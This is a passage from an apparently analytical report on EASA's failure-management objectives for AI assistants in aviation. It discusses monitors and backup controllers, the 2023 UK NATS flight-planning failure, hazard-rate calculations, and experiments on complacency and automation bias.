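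5. Under HF-32, it proposes the standby transmitter.
6. Under HF-33, the controller confirms, and the assistant switches over and makes a test call.
7. The failure goes into the log, and under HF-34 the assistant tells the controller that the log exists.

In step 6, the assistant could make matters worse by sending the three unsent clearances, because the aircraft have moved since it composed them. The controller, or the assistant with the controller's approval, has to work out new ones. HF-33 refers to resolving the failure, but repairing the radio does not resolve the traffic situation that built up during the outage.

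The rest of the chain is intact. Both the failure and the evidence for it are outside the trained model. The part of the assistant that interprets the evidence and chooses a remedy still works, so the controller has no special reason to distrust its proposal. The case does not quite fit any of the three conditions under HF-06, because the assistant is functioning, its clearances are correct and its information is sound. EASA covers it separately by asking that the system check the services it relies on.

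Even this failure takes time to confirm. Suppose the assistant's only evidence is missing readbacks, and pilots fail to answer one call in twenty for ordinary reasons. A single silence would then be weak evidence. Three in a row would be convincing, because if silences are independent, that would happen by chance in only about one in 8,000 sequences of three calls (20 × 20 × 20). But waiting for the third call might take half a minute, while aircraft continue to fly on old clearances. A power sensor on the transmitter would confirm the failure sooner, so the designer's choice of sensors may matter more here than the quality of the AI.

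### A misplaced runway

EASA's use cases include a visual landing guidance system that it studied with the company Daedalean. The following example is a hypothetical failure of a generic aid of that type. A camera films the view ahead, a neural network locates the runway in each image, and a display shows the pilot how to stay lined up with it. On a bright evening after rain, the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway and reports its position with 99.9% confidence.

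| Provision | What the check examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-05 | Whether light, weather and distance lie inside the ODD | Pass: the ODD includes low sun and wet surfaces |
| EXP-06 | Whether the reported position is plausible and steady | Pass: the taxiway is long, straight and roughly where a runway could be |
| EXP-07 | Whether confidence is above the minimum | Pass |
| HF-06 | Whether any function of the aid has a problem | The aid finds none |
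| SRM-02, off switch | Whether the pilot turns the aid off | Only if the pilot already suspects it |

The process fails at its first step, diagnosis. Without a diagnosis, the aid has nothing to present under HF-31 and no remedy to propose under HF-32, so the pilot never starts the procedures learned under EXP-18 and the failure log stays empty. At Level 2B the aid could make things worse, because HF-08 calls for a system that can support its positions with arguments. A pilot who questioned the guidance might then receive a well-presented argument for landing on the taxiway.

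Better calibration would not solve this. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated aid that reported 99.9% confidence on each of 10,000 approaches would still be wrong on about ten of them, and its display would look the same on those ten as on the rest.

The table may also overstate how well the input check works. Larwood and colleagues suggest notifying the operator when a system reaches the edge of its ODD, but warn that the edge could be hard to detect. They also call the validation of ODDs an open research question and note that AI systems routinely lack the established techniques for quantifying uncertainty. An aid could therefore leave the conditions it was designed for without triggering any monitor.

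If the runway is visible, the pilot could look outside and see that the guidance points to the taxiway. This defence comes from the pilot, not from anything in section 4.5, and it is weaker in haze or glare.

### The limits of self-diagnosis

A system can determine that its own output is inappropriate only if it has evidence about the right answer that it did not use to produce that output. If it had a better estimate of the runway's position from the start, its designers would normally have based the guidance on it. Self-diagnosis therefore works best when the extra evidence arrives too late or is too coarse to provide the answer itself.

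The climb assistant can benefit from evidence that arrives after it has given its advice. If it predicts a climb of 1,500 feet per minute and the aircraft climbs at 900, radar will show the aircraft 600 feet below the prediction after one minute. The assistant could then withdraw its advice and alert the controller. This would help if the crossing traffic were five minutes away, but perhaps not if it were one minute away.

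Spoken interfaces are another favourable case, and EASA's guidance on them under HF-21 is more concrete than anything in section 4.5. The system should measure how well it interprets speech. When its precision is no longer sufficient, it should announce that it intends to suspend the spoken interface and state which other means of interaction to use. Simply muting the interface is not acceptable. Such a system can estimate its own performance because people correct it, for example when a pilot has to repeat a request three times. The landing aid receives no such correction while the pilot follows its guidance.

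A related difficulty is that, under HF-33, the system that failed also proposes the solution and acts on it. This is acceptable when the transmitter has failed and the assistant has not. If the failure lies in the part that interprets the situation, the proposal may rest on the same mistake as the original output, and the end user would again be approving advice they cannot check. Restarting may clear a frozen program, but the model does not change in service, so the landing aid would examine the same image and find the same taxiway.

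A safer design would have conventional software, rather than the model, select the remedy from a list of options and their consequences that the designers wrote and tested in advance. EASA's reference to an emergency checklist fits this approach. But the agency also observes that complex, abnormal situations may not be definable in advance, so any list will have gaps. In those situations, the sensible default is to withdraw the AI function and hand over to a person or a backup, provided that one of them is ready.

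That condition is hardest to meet where the AI has replaced a person. AIN's *EASA addresses AI implementation updated concept paper* (2024), a trade-press report, describes Proxima, EASA's example of a Level 2B virtual co-pilot. Proxima could make single-pilot operations easier, monitor the pilot's mental and physical state, and identify and manage failure scenarios. If Proxima failed, a pilot flying alone would lose the assistant meant to help with failures and would have no second pilot to help instead.

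### Whether independent monitoring is the answer

The AI may not need to diagnose itself, because a separate monitor can do it. SRM-02 provides for this, and says that the safety requirements may include independence between the protective layer and the AI. In the landing example, a monitor could calculate the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and compare it with a map of the airport. If the taxiway is 150 metres from the runway, the disagreement would be obvious. The monitor also has an easier job than the aid, since it only has to rule out dangerous errors, not guide the landing.

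This works well against the taxiway error, but it can miss smaller errors. Suppose the monitor reacts only to differences of more than 50 metres, to avoid false alarms. If the network identifies the correct runway but places it 30 metres to one side, the monitor raises no alarm. On a runway 45 metres wide, the edge is 22.5 metres from the centreline, so an aircraft that followed the guidance exactly would touch down with its centre beyond the edge. A tighter limit would catch this error but cause more false alarms.

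The monitor also needs a source of information that is available when the aid is in use. If satellite navigation were always accurate enough to guide the landing, operators would have less reason to install a camera. The camera is most valuable when the satellite signal is missing or jammed, which is also when this monitor cannot make its comparison. An applicant could prohibit use of the aid whenever the monitor is unavailable, but pilots would lose the aid when they most wanted it. A second neural network that used the same camera would be available whenever the aid was, but it would be less independent. If its developers had trained it on similar images, it might well select the same taxiway.

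Finally, when two sources give different positions, the monitor can establish that at least one is wrong, but it may not be able to tell which. It cannot explain what went wrong and why, which HF-31 requires. The missing explanation may not matter on a landing. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second on the usual three-degree path descends at about 3.7 metres per second, so from 200 feet (61 metres) it has roughly 17 seconds until touchdown. The pilot has no time to consider a root cause, and "Runway position disagrees: go around" is enough, because abandoning the landing is safe whichever source is wrong.

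For failures that the AI cannot recognise, then, section 4.5 has the steps in the wrong order. A detected disagreement should lead straight to a safe action, and diagnosis should come later. SRM-02, with its passivation and traditional backup, suits this better than HF-31 to HF-33. But SRM-02 applies only if the applicant concludes under SRM-01 that too much risk remains after its coverage of the explainability and learning assurance objectives. An applicant that met all those objectives could argue that it needed no extra layer, although learning assurance allows a small error rate inside the ODD. The safety assessment might still require an extra layer to meet the redundancy and probability targets that aviation engineers normally use.

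### A help desk in the cockpit

Parts of the MOC for HF-32, such as expected restoration times, progress updates, milestones and support channels, seem to come from IT service management. They suit an office worker whose email server is down but are little use to a pilot 17 seconds from touchdown. If the trained model itself is at fault, the crew also can't be given a restoration time during the flight, because a correction would mean changing the model and approving it again.

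Some of this guidance does suit other end users. A maintenance engineer who uses AI to find damage in X-ray images can put an inspection aside and call the supplier. A supervisor in a control centre may want to know whether a tool will be back in ten minutes or three hours, because that affects how much traffic the centre can accept. The words "if applicable" in the MOC let applicants leave out guidance that does not fit, but EASA could have separated advice on what to do in the next few seconds from advice for the rest of the day.

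Section 4.5 also gives no figures for what share of failures the system should detect, how soon it should alert the end user or how many false alerts are tolerable. EXP-19 specifies only that information should allow corrective action "in a timely manner". The right values will differ between a cockpit and a hangar, so universal figures would make little sense. But EASA could have asked applicants to set and justify their own, as it does in SA-03 for the targets and thresholds used in continuous safety assessment after a system enters service.

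The choice of values has large effects. Suppose a landing aid seriously misplaces the runway once in 10,000 approaches. An independent monitor that catches 90% of these cases reduces silent failures to one in 100,000 approaches. If the monitor also raises a false alert once in 1,000 approaches, crews will receive about ten false alerts for every genuine one. Each false alert causes a go-around, and pilots may learn to hesitate before obeying later alerts. An applicant could report the 90% detection rate and omit the false-alert rate without contradicting HF-31 to HF-34.

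## Ordinary software fault handling and the 2023 UK flight-planning failure

EASA's failure objectives assume that failures are detected. Engineers of ordinary software put much of their effort into that detection and automate most of the steps that follow. The software detects a wrong state, keeps it from affecting other systems, switches to a backup or a safe mode, restarts the failed part and logs what happened. When the UK's flight-planning system failed on 28 August 2023, the first steps worked within 20 seconds, but the rest took people most of the day.

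### The standard techniques

The simplest fault detector is a watchdog, a timer that a program has to reset at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the computer. A watchdog can't detect wrong results from a program that is still running.

Designers check results with redundant channels, which are several computers doing the same job. Two channels can reveal a disagreement, and with three, the majority can outvote a faulty one. This works well against random hardware faults. If two channels each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours.

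That calculation no longer holds if both channels run the same program, because an input that defeats one will also defeat the other. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising AI agents in engineering work, these shared faults are the main common-cause concern in the digital controls of nuclear plants. The established defence is to use dissimilar channels, which run different programs to do the same job.

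A run-time monitor goes further and hands control to a simpler, proven function. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, first proposed as a safe way to test new controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects between them. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller runs alongside a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

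The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. Suppose a drone flies towards a boundary at 20 metres per second and its safe controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so the drone needs 50 metres to stop. If detection and switching take half a second, the monitor must act at least 60 metres from the boundary. If a person has to do the braking and needs another five seconds to react, the distance grows to 160 metres.

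Designers disagree about which parts of a system they need to prove. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school in which they must prove the safe controller, the monitor and the switching logic. Another school makes no assumptions about the backup controller, because the system can always return to the last safe trajectory it computed. Neither approach removes the need for other defences. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) that a single fail-safe technique is seldom adequate and that designers usually need two or more.

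### One flight plan and two identical computers

NATS provides air traffic control in most of the UK's controlled airspace. Its flight-planning system, FPRSA-R, receives flight plans from Eurocontrol, which coordinates Europe's air traffic network, and converts them into a format that NATS's other systems can use. FPRSA-R followed rules that programmers had written and did not use machine learning. It had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018.

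At 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, it received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) later appointed an independent panel to examine what followed. In the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the panel found that the plan complied fully with international rules. Eurocontrol had added extra waypoints to it, as it normally does. FPRSA-R then tried to extract the part of the route that lay in UK airspace:

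1. It correctly identified the entry point, APSOV.
2. It found a possible exit point, SITET, but rejected it because the airline's original plan did not contain it.
3. It rejected the next candidate, ETRAT, for the same reason.
4. The third candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the software accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.
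5. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered.

The software detected that this was impossible and raised a critical exception, an error of last resort. The primary computer disconnected itself so that no corrupt data could reach controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected for the same reason. The backup was there mainly to cover hardware failures. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

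NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate names and described how to handle them in its design guide, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when coding. NATS explains in its final report that testing did not reveal the omission because the failure occurred only when one flight plan combined six attributes. NATS used dissimilar software in its radio and radar systems, but considered it too costly for flight plans.

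Detection and containment therefore worked. NATS found no safety incidents that resulted from the failure, although the UK had lost its automatic flight-plan processing.

### Four hours to find the cause

Engineers at the Swanwick control centre received an immediate alert that processing had stopped. The log contained the time of the problem and an array of data, but did not identify the flight plan. The engineers restarted the software at 08:59 without success. An on-call specialist joined remotely at 09:06 and had run out of options by 10:12. He drove to the site, arriving at 11:47, and the team spent the next 35 minutes trying to restart the whole system, including the hardware.

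Restarting FPRSA-R could not work because the message switch that supplied it with flight plans kept each plan in a "pending" queue until FPRSA-R acknowledged it. FPRSA-R had shut down before acknowledging the Los Angeles plan, so whenever the connection returned, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R shut down again.

Staff had created a separate "pause" queue, which held back new plans but did not affect the one already pending. They believed the switch was sending nothing. NATS found that this belief led them to rule out a single flight plan as the cause and look for more complex faults inside FPRSA-R.

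At 12:39, a NATS design expert contacted the manufacturer, which had built both systems. By 12:58, the manufacturer had told the switch's operator how to isolate the pending messages. Nobody yet knew why the plan caused the exception, but isolating the messages would keep the plan from reaching FPRSA-R. Finding this remedy had taken almost four and a half hours, and the manufacturer had been involved for only the last 19 minutes. After testing, and a delay caused partly by a password problem, automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

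Meanwhile, staff entered data by hand. The CAA panel puts their capacity at about 60 flight plans per hour, compared with 700 to 800 processed automatically in a typical busy hour. Another system held flight data for the next four hours, but that data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or altitude. Staff therefore prioritised updates for aircraft already in the air. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights per hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00, although staff exempted 365 flights. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

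In its preliminary report, NATS (2023) counted 5,592 flights in UK airspace that day against a forecast of 7,536, a shortfall of about 26%. Airlines probably cancelled more than 1,500 flights, and about 575 others left an average of nearly two hours late. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

The panel and NATS still disagree about the design. NATS argues that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, so stopping was the safest option. The panel says the design should have provided better protection, such as quarantining the plan that caused the problem. NATS's argument is reasonable for the first shutdown but weaker for the second, because by then two computers had stopped on the same plan within seconds. In hindsight, the manufacturer agreed that the design should have kept the backup from receiving data that had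 already stopped the primary.

### What HF-31 to HF-33 would have asked

The EASA objectives did not apply to this system. They also concern end users, whereas the people who most needed a diagnosis were engineers. The comparison is still useful because the failure was announced immediately but was hard to diagnose.

HF-31 calls for information about what went wrong, why, and with what effect. The alert covered what went wrong but not why. The software was processing the plan when it stopped, so designers could probably have made it record which plan it was and which check failed. An alert such as "Both computers stopped on the same plan: UK exit before entry" would have pointed engineers towards the right remedy.

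The effect was also unclear. According to NATS, some staff thought restrictions would be needed only towards the end of the four hours covered by the stored data. NATS estimates that manual updating can keep up for about two hours. A message under HF-31 could have given staff the two-hour figure from the start.

Under HF-32, the system should propose a solution or workaround. NATS already had a workaround: trained staff could enter the data manually under established procedures, and this kept the operation safe. But NATS could not estimate when normal service would return, and its first conference call with airlines began more than three hours after the failure. It would also have been hard for FPRSA-R to propose the right repair by itself, because the repeated shutdowns came from its interaction with another system.

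Under HF-33, the system would carry out the solution after a person confirmed it. An engineer might have approved "Move this plan to a separate queue and restart" within minutes if the diagnosis was right, but otherwise HF-33 would only have made it easier to repeat a useless restart. The support function also has to keep working during the failure. NATS discovered that its central control tool could not control FPRSA-R while both computers were in maintenance mode, so engineers had to access them another way.

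### How the two approaches differ

| Question | Ordinary software fault handling | Failure management for a human-AI team |
|---|---|---|
| What is detected? | A crash, a missed deadline, a disagreement between channels or a value that breaks a rule | All of these, plus wrong output from a system that is running normally |
| By what reference? | A specification, a fixed limit or another channel | An independent source, later evidence or the end user's judgement; sometimes nothing is available in time |
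| Who recovers? | Software first, then engineers | The end user, with the system proposing and carrying out a remedy |
| In what time? | Often within seconds if a backup works; hours if engineers have to find the cause | Whatever the task allows, which may be seconds on a landing |
| How is success shown? | Tests against requirements, including deliberate faults | Trials that measure whether people notice and recover, although HF-31 to HF-34 set no such test |

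The second row describes the main difficulty. FPRSA-R could detect its own mistake because a flight cannot leave a country's airspace before entering it. Suppose a learned component did the same job and chose an exit point 40 miles west of the correct one. The exit would still come after the entry, and the format would be valid. The watchdog would detect that the program was running normally, and an identical backup would produce the same route. The system would not shut down or delay passengers, but it would show controllers the wrong route.

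Ordinary software can also give wrong answers that look valid, but a trained model usually gives a plausible answer even for an input it handles badly, and its developers may have no exact rule for checking that answer. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that conventional redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated and design-level faults, which are common in learned components. It recommends that channels use different algorithms or types of sensor so that they have fewer ways of failing together.

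A Simplex monitor can help where designers can define a safe limit, such as a minimum distance from the ground. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the monitor restricts the learned controller's authority to conditions in which the safety assumptions still hold, but does not make the controller fully verifiable. A route that is wrong but flyable may not cross any such limit, so the monitor may miss it.

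### How much the monitor and the person must catch

How much protection a system needs depends on the consequences of a failure. Under CS 25.1309, the specification that AMC 25.1309 accompanies, a failure with more severe effects must be less likely.

| Severity | Typical effect | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, for reference |
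| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or significantly more work | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to work accurately, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the strictest figure comes from an overall target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems combined. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

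Now suppose an AI-based system produces dangerous wrong output at a rate r per flight hour. A monitor misses a wrong output with probability m, and the person then misses it with probability h. If every failure that the monitor catches ends safely, then:

hazard rate = r × m × h

As an illustration, if r is 10⁻⁴, or one wrong output in 10,000 flight hours, and the limit for a hazardous condition is 10⁻⁷, then m × h can be at most 10⁻³. If the person misses half of the errors that get past the monitor, h is 0.5 and m can be at most 2 × 10⁻³, so the monitor must catch at least 998 of every 1,000 wrong outputs.

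That would be difficult to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that m is no higher than 2 × 10⁻³, an applicant would need about 1,500 independent wrong outputs with no misses. At one wrong output per 10,000 hours, collecting them in service would take 15 million flight hours. The applicant would therefore have to create wrong outputs for the test, and the result would be reliable only to the extent that they resembled real ones.

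The value of h is even less secure, because it depends on what people do when no alert sounds. If c is the probability that they check the output anyway, and d is the probability that a check reveals the error, then:

h = 1 − c × d

With c at 0.625 and d at 0.8, h is 0.5. If people learn to rely on the monitor and check only one output in twenty, c falls to 0.05 and h rises to 0.96. If they stop checking altogether, h is 1.

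Their reliance would be understandable. With r at 10⁻⁴ and m at 2 × 10⁻³, a wrong output gets past the monitor once in five million flight hours, so almost no pilot would ever find one by checking. The errors the monitor misses are also likely to be the most plausible ones, which lowers d further.

If the applicant assumed an h of 0.5, a rise to 1 would only double the hazard rate. A more optimistic assumption is much more dangerous. With h at 0.01, the applicant could justify a monitor that missed one wrong output in ten. If people relied entirely on its alerts, h would be 1 and the hazard rate would be 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the limit.

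The formula also leaves out people who receive an alert and fail to act on it. If a is the probability of that, the full expression is:

hazard rate = r × [m × h + (1 − m) × a]

If m × h is already at its limit of 10⁻³, an a of 10⁻³ would roughly double the hazard rate. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, formally verified a model of a pilot working with a rule-based software copilot in an air taxi. They assumed that the pilot responds to messages about unreliable sensors, which amounts to setting a to zero, and left missing or late responses to future work. Automatic switching, as in Simplex, avoids this dependence on the person if a safe backup exists.

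EASA's initial exclusion of development assurance levels A and B makes the near-term problem easier, because a function whose failure would be hazardous normally requires level B. For a major failure condition, the limit is 10⁻⁵, so with the same r, m × h can be as high as 0.1. A monitor that caught 90% of wrong outputs would meet this limit even if the person caught none of the rest.

For hazardous conditions, an applicant would be wise to set h to 1 unless there is good evidence for a lower value. Compared with assuming h is 0.5, this only halves the permitted m, from 2 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻³. Evidence for a lower h would have to come from people who received no alert, as in experiments on silent failures.

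## Experiments on noticing automation that fails silently

The hardest value to defend in the hazard calculation is h, the probability that a person misses a wrong output when no alert sounds. Long before anyone proposed machine learning for cockpits, psychologists studied this by having people use conventional automation, making it fail without warning and recording who noticed.

Researchers call it complacency when people monitor automation too loosely to notice when it malfunctions, and automation bias when people rely on an automated cue instead of looking for other information and weighing it. Complacency usually shows up as an omission, while automation bias can lead to errors of omission or commission.

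### Monitoring while busy

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports what it describes as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants then had to spot unaided.

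Reliability here means the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants, it stayed constant at either a low or a high level. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures than those with varying reliability.

The constant condition included automation that was consistently poor, so high reliability alone does not explain the result, and predictability seems to matter too. Perhaps people decide early how often to check and have no reason to reconsider if nothing changes.

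When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because the tracking and fuel tasks also needed attention. An applicant who tested a controller's assistant in a quiet sector, with no other tasks, could get similarly good results that overstate how well controllers would notice failures when busy.

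But removing the other tasks does not always solve the problem. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, drivers had to watch for hazards that represented possible automation failures. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. Complacency is not inevitable, though. An earlier air traffic simulation did not find that people with a conflict-detection aid were less alert than people without one, or that they caught fewer of the conflicts the aid missed, although the researchers had expected both.

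In the 1993 experiments, each person spent two hours with a simple simulation and met repeated failures in that time, so the results cannot be used to estimate h for an airline cockpit. They do show that divided attention and unchanging automation make misses more likely.

### The false engine fire

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which eighty students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students using it responded far less often than those who had only the flight instruments. They had become less vigilant than the other group, although all the students were volunteers with no career or passengers to worry about.

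Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on electronic displays. In simulated flights, the pilots could make both kinds of error. They could miss an event when the automation gave no prompt, or respond to a false engine-fire message by treating a healthy engine as if it were on fire.

Experienced pilots were still susceptible to complacency and automation bias. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that both affect experts as well as novices, and that imperfect decision aids lead to errors of omission and commission.

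When the pilots described after the flights how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, Mosier and colleagues report. After a false fire message, for example, a pilot could sincerely recall other signs of a fire. An applicant who relies on post-trial interviews may therefore hear about cross-checks that never confirmed anything. Recordings of what the display showed and where the pilot looked would be better evidence.

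Later experiments distinguished three ways people come to follow wrong advice from automation. They may not gather all the information needed to check the advice. They may gather that information but discount whatever contradicts the advice. Or they may look at the contradictory information without taking it in.

A more prominent display could help if the controller who got the wrong climb advice never looks at the aircraft's actual climb rate, but it probably won't if the controller sees the slow climb and assumes the assistant knows better. In the hazard calculation, not looking lowers c, the probability that a person checks, while the other two problems lower d, the probability that a check reveals the error. Counting how often users open a second source of information measures only c.

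### Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

People may cope worse with failures as automation takes over more of a task. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends this view, called the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls harder. Its main evidence is a meta-analysis that members of the group published in 2014, covering 18 experiments.

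"DOA" stands for degree of automation. The meta-analysis divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a system does more within a stage or takes on a later one. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by the measured result, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings. A tau of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it always fell.

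| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore went with better routine performance and a somewhat lower workload, but with worse performance after a breakdown and poorer situation awareness. These figures measure how consistent the direction of the effect was, not its size, because the analysts ranked two conditions differently only if the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. For example, a tau of −0.34 does not mean that people missed 34% more failures.

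The last row is more relevant to silent failures than the second. The second concerns taking over a task after the automation has stopped doing it altogether, which is different from noticing that something is subtly wrong. The analysts counted omission and commission errors under situation awareness, as signs that people had not realised the automation was mistaken. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no relation to it in four and rose in two. The average only just reached statistical significance.

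The largest change appeared where automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, automation's correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and its correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people keep a better grasp of the situation when they choose actions themselves, and lose it when a system chooses for them.

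This is plausible, but the second figure, a correlation of −0.90, is weak evidence. Judging by the results for individual experiments, only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. That is a poor basis for a design rule, though it is a good reason to run more such experiments.

If the boundary is real, it falls roughly between EASA's Level 1A, where a system analyses information, and Level 1B, where it supports a choice. EASA expects more commission errors one step later, with the move from 1B to 2A. The climb assistant is only Level 1B, but people may already be less able to catch its mistakes. A display that gave only the predicted climb rate would leave the controller to work out whether to grant the climb.

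### The dispute over licensed operators

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms for nuclear plants, doubt that any of this applies to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they first note that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Two of those four tested military personnel, who did a task outside their expertise in one experiment and a task that only partly matched it in the other. The remaining two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

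Of those four experiments, only the one with controllers produced a correlation for performance after a breakdown, and it was zero. The meta-analysis therefore contained almost no evidence on how experts perform when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that its predictions may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They object to applying those predictions to complex workplaces without warning that data are lacking.

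*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Licensed crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. During the work, a valve failed to close.

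Measured situation awareness rose with automation, although according to the lumberjack effect, the crews with the most automation should have understood the situation least and handled the failure worst. The expected effects on workload and on handling the failure did not appear. These results seriously challenge the lumberjack effect because the crews were qualified people doing something close to their real job.

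Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The valve failed, while the procedure system kept working. A working aid may well help a crew to find a stuck valve, and a more capable aid may help more.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various plant parameters were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. They reported more "out-of-the-loop" problems, the difficulties of people who have lost touch with what a system is doing, when they had more automation.
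- There were only eight crews.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test whether routine gains come at the price of worse performance in failures.

The first objection matters most for AI-based systems. When a controller gets wrong climb advice, the assistant itself has failed and there is no separate fault to search for, which is the reverse of the nuclear crews' situation.

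Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in their response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). Their later paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), examines how failure is defined and reviews three aviation events that do not fit a narrow definition. They are right to question that definition, because automation can work as designed and still do harm, for instance when a sensor supplies wrong data. An experiment that counted only a broken aid as a failure would leave such events out. Even so, an experiment with a stuck valve is a poor test of how people respond to confident, wrong advice.

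An experiment with so few crews can fail to find a difference that would matter a great deal in service. Suppose crews with one version of an aid miss one failure in ten. If eight crews each meet one failure, there is a 43% chance that all eight catch it (0.9⁸ = 0.43). Even if all eight do, the true miss rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

Another weakness of the awareness measure was that operators completed it at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had happened. In slides about an earlier nuclear simulator experiment, Skraaning and Jamieson (2018) describe a broader method, which looked for out-of-the-loop events by combining several indicators, including task performance, simulator logs, video and interviews. An expert observer also used buttons to record whether an operator was in the loop. Applicants could borrow this approach, since it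 does not depend on one questionnaire or on what operators remember.

Other results from the same industry suggest the opposite. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants. At the higher level of automation, operators performed better and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell. These results match three of the four rows in the table above. Tao did not test the fourth, performance after a breakdown.

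Supporters of the lumberjack effect also cite accidents. In one set of 26 automation-related aviation accidents and incidents, 58% involved people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. The problem therefore occurs among professionals outside the laboratory, but we cannot estimate how often from these cases, because nobody recorded the flights on which a pilot noticed a similar failure and dealt with it.

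### What separates the two settings

The laboratory experiments and the nuclear simulator differed in so many ways that no single difference can explain the results.

| | Typical experiment in the meta-analysis | Nuclear simulator experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People | Students | Licensed operating crews |
| Task | Simplified, usually alongside one or two others | A realistic test procedure with no competing task |
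| What failed | The automation | A valve in the plant |
| Surprise | A sudden breakdown after a period of reliable service | A stuck valve in each of four scenarios |
| Preparation | No training that included a first failure | Professional training in running the plant |

The crews may have done well because of their expertise. A licensed operator knows how a relief system should behave and can recognise a reading that does not fit. But the crews had no competing task, and in the 1993 experiments people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was all they had to do. By the second scenario, the crews also had reason to expect a stuck valve. Students might have done well too under those conditions.

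To settle the question, an experiment would need to test many more than eight licensed crews, giving them an aid that itself goes wrong without warning while they have other work to do.

Jamieson and Skraaning question only whether more automation makes experts worse at handling failures. They do not show that experts reliably notice silent ones. If pilots missed half of all silent failures at every degree of automation, they would show no lumberjack effect, but h would still be 0.5. An applicant therefore cannot cite the nuclear experiment as evidence for a low miss rate.

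### What changes detection

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that ordinary practice does not overcome complacency. This makes sense, because people who practice with reliable automation mostly learn that it is reliable. The review also concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

That second conclusion may be slightly too strong. Before the review, experiments with students and professional pilots had shown that automation bias persisted despite better displays and explicit training to verify what the automation did. But training specifically about automation bias and the errors it causes did reduce omissions among the students. The content of the training may therefore matter more than the amount.

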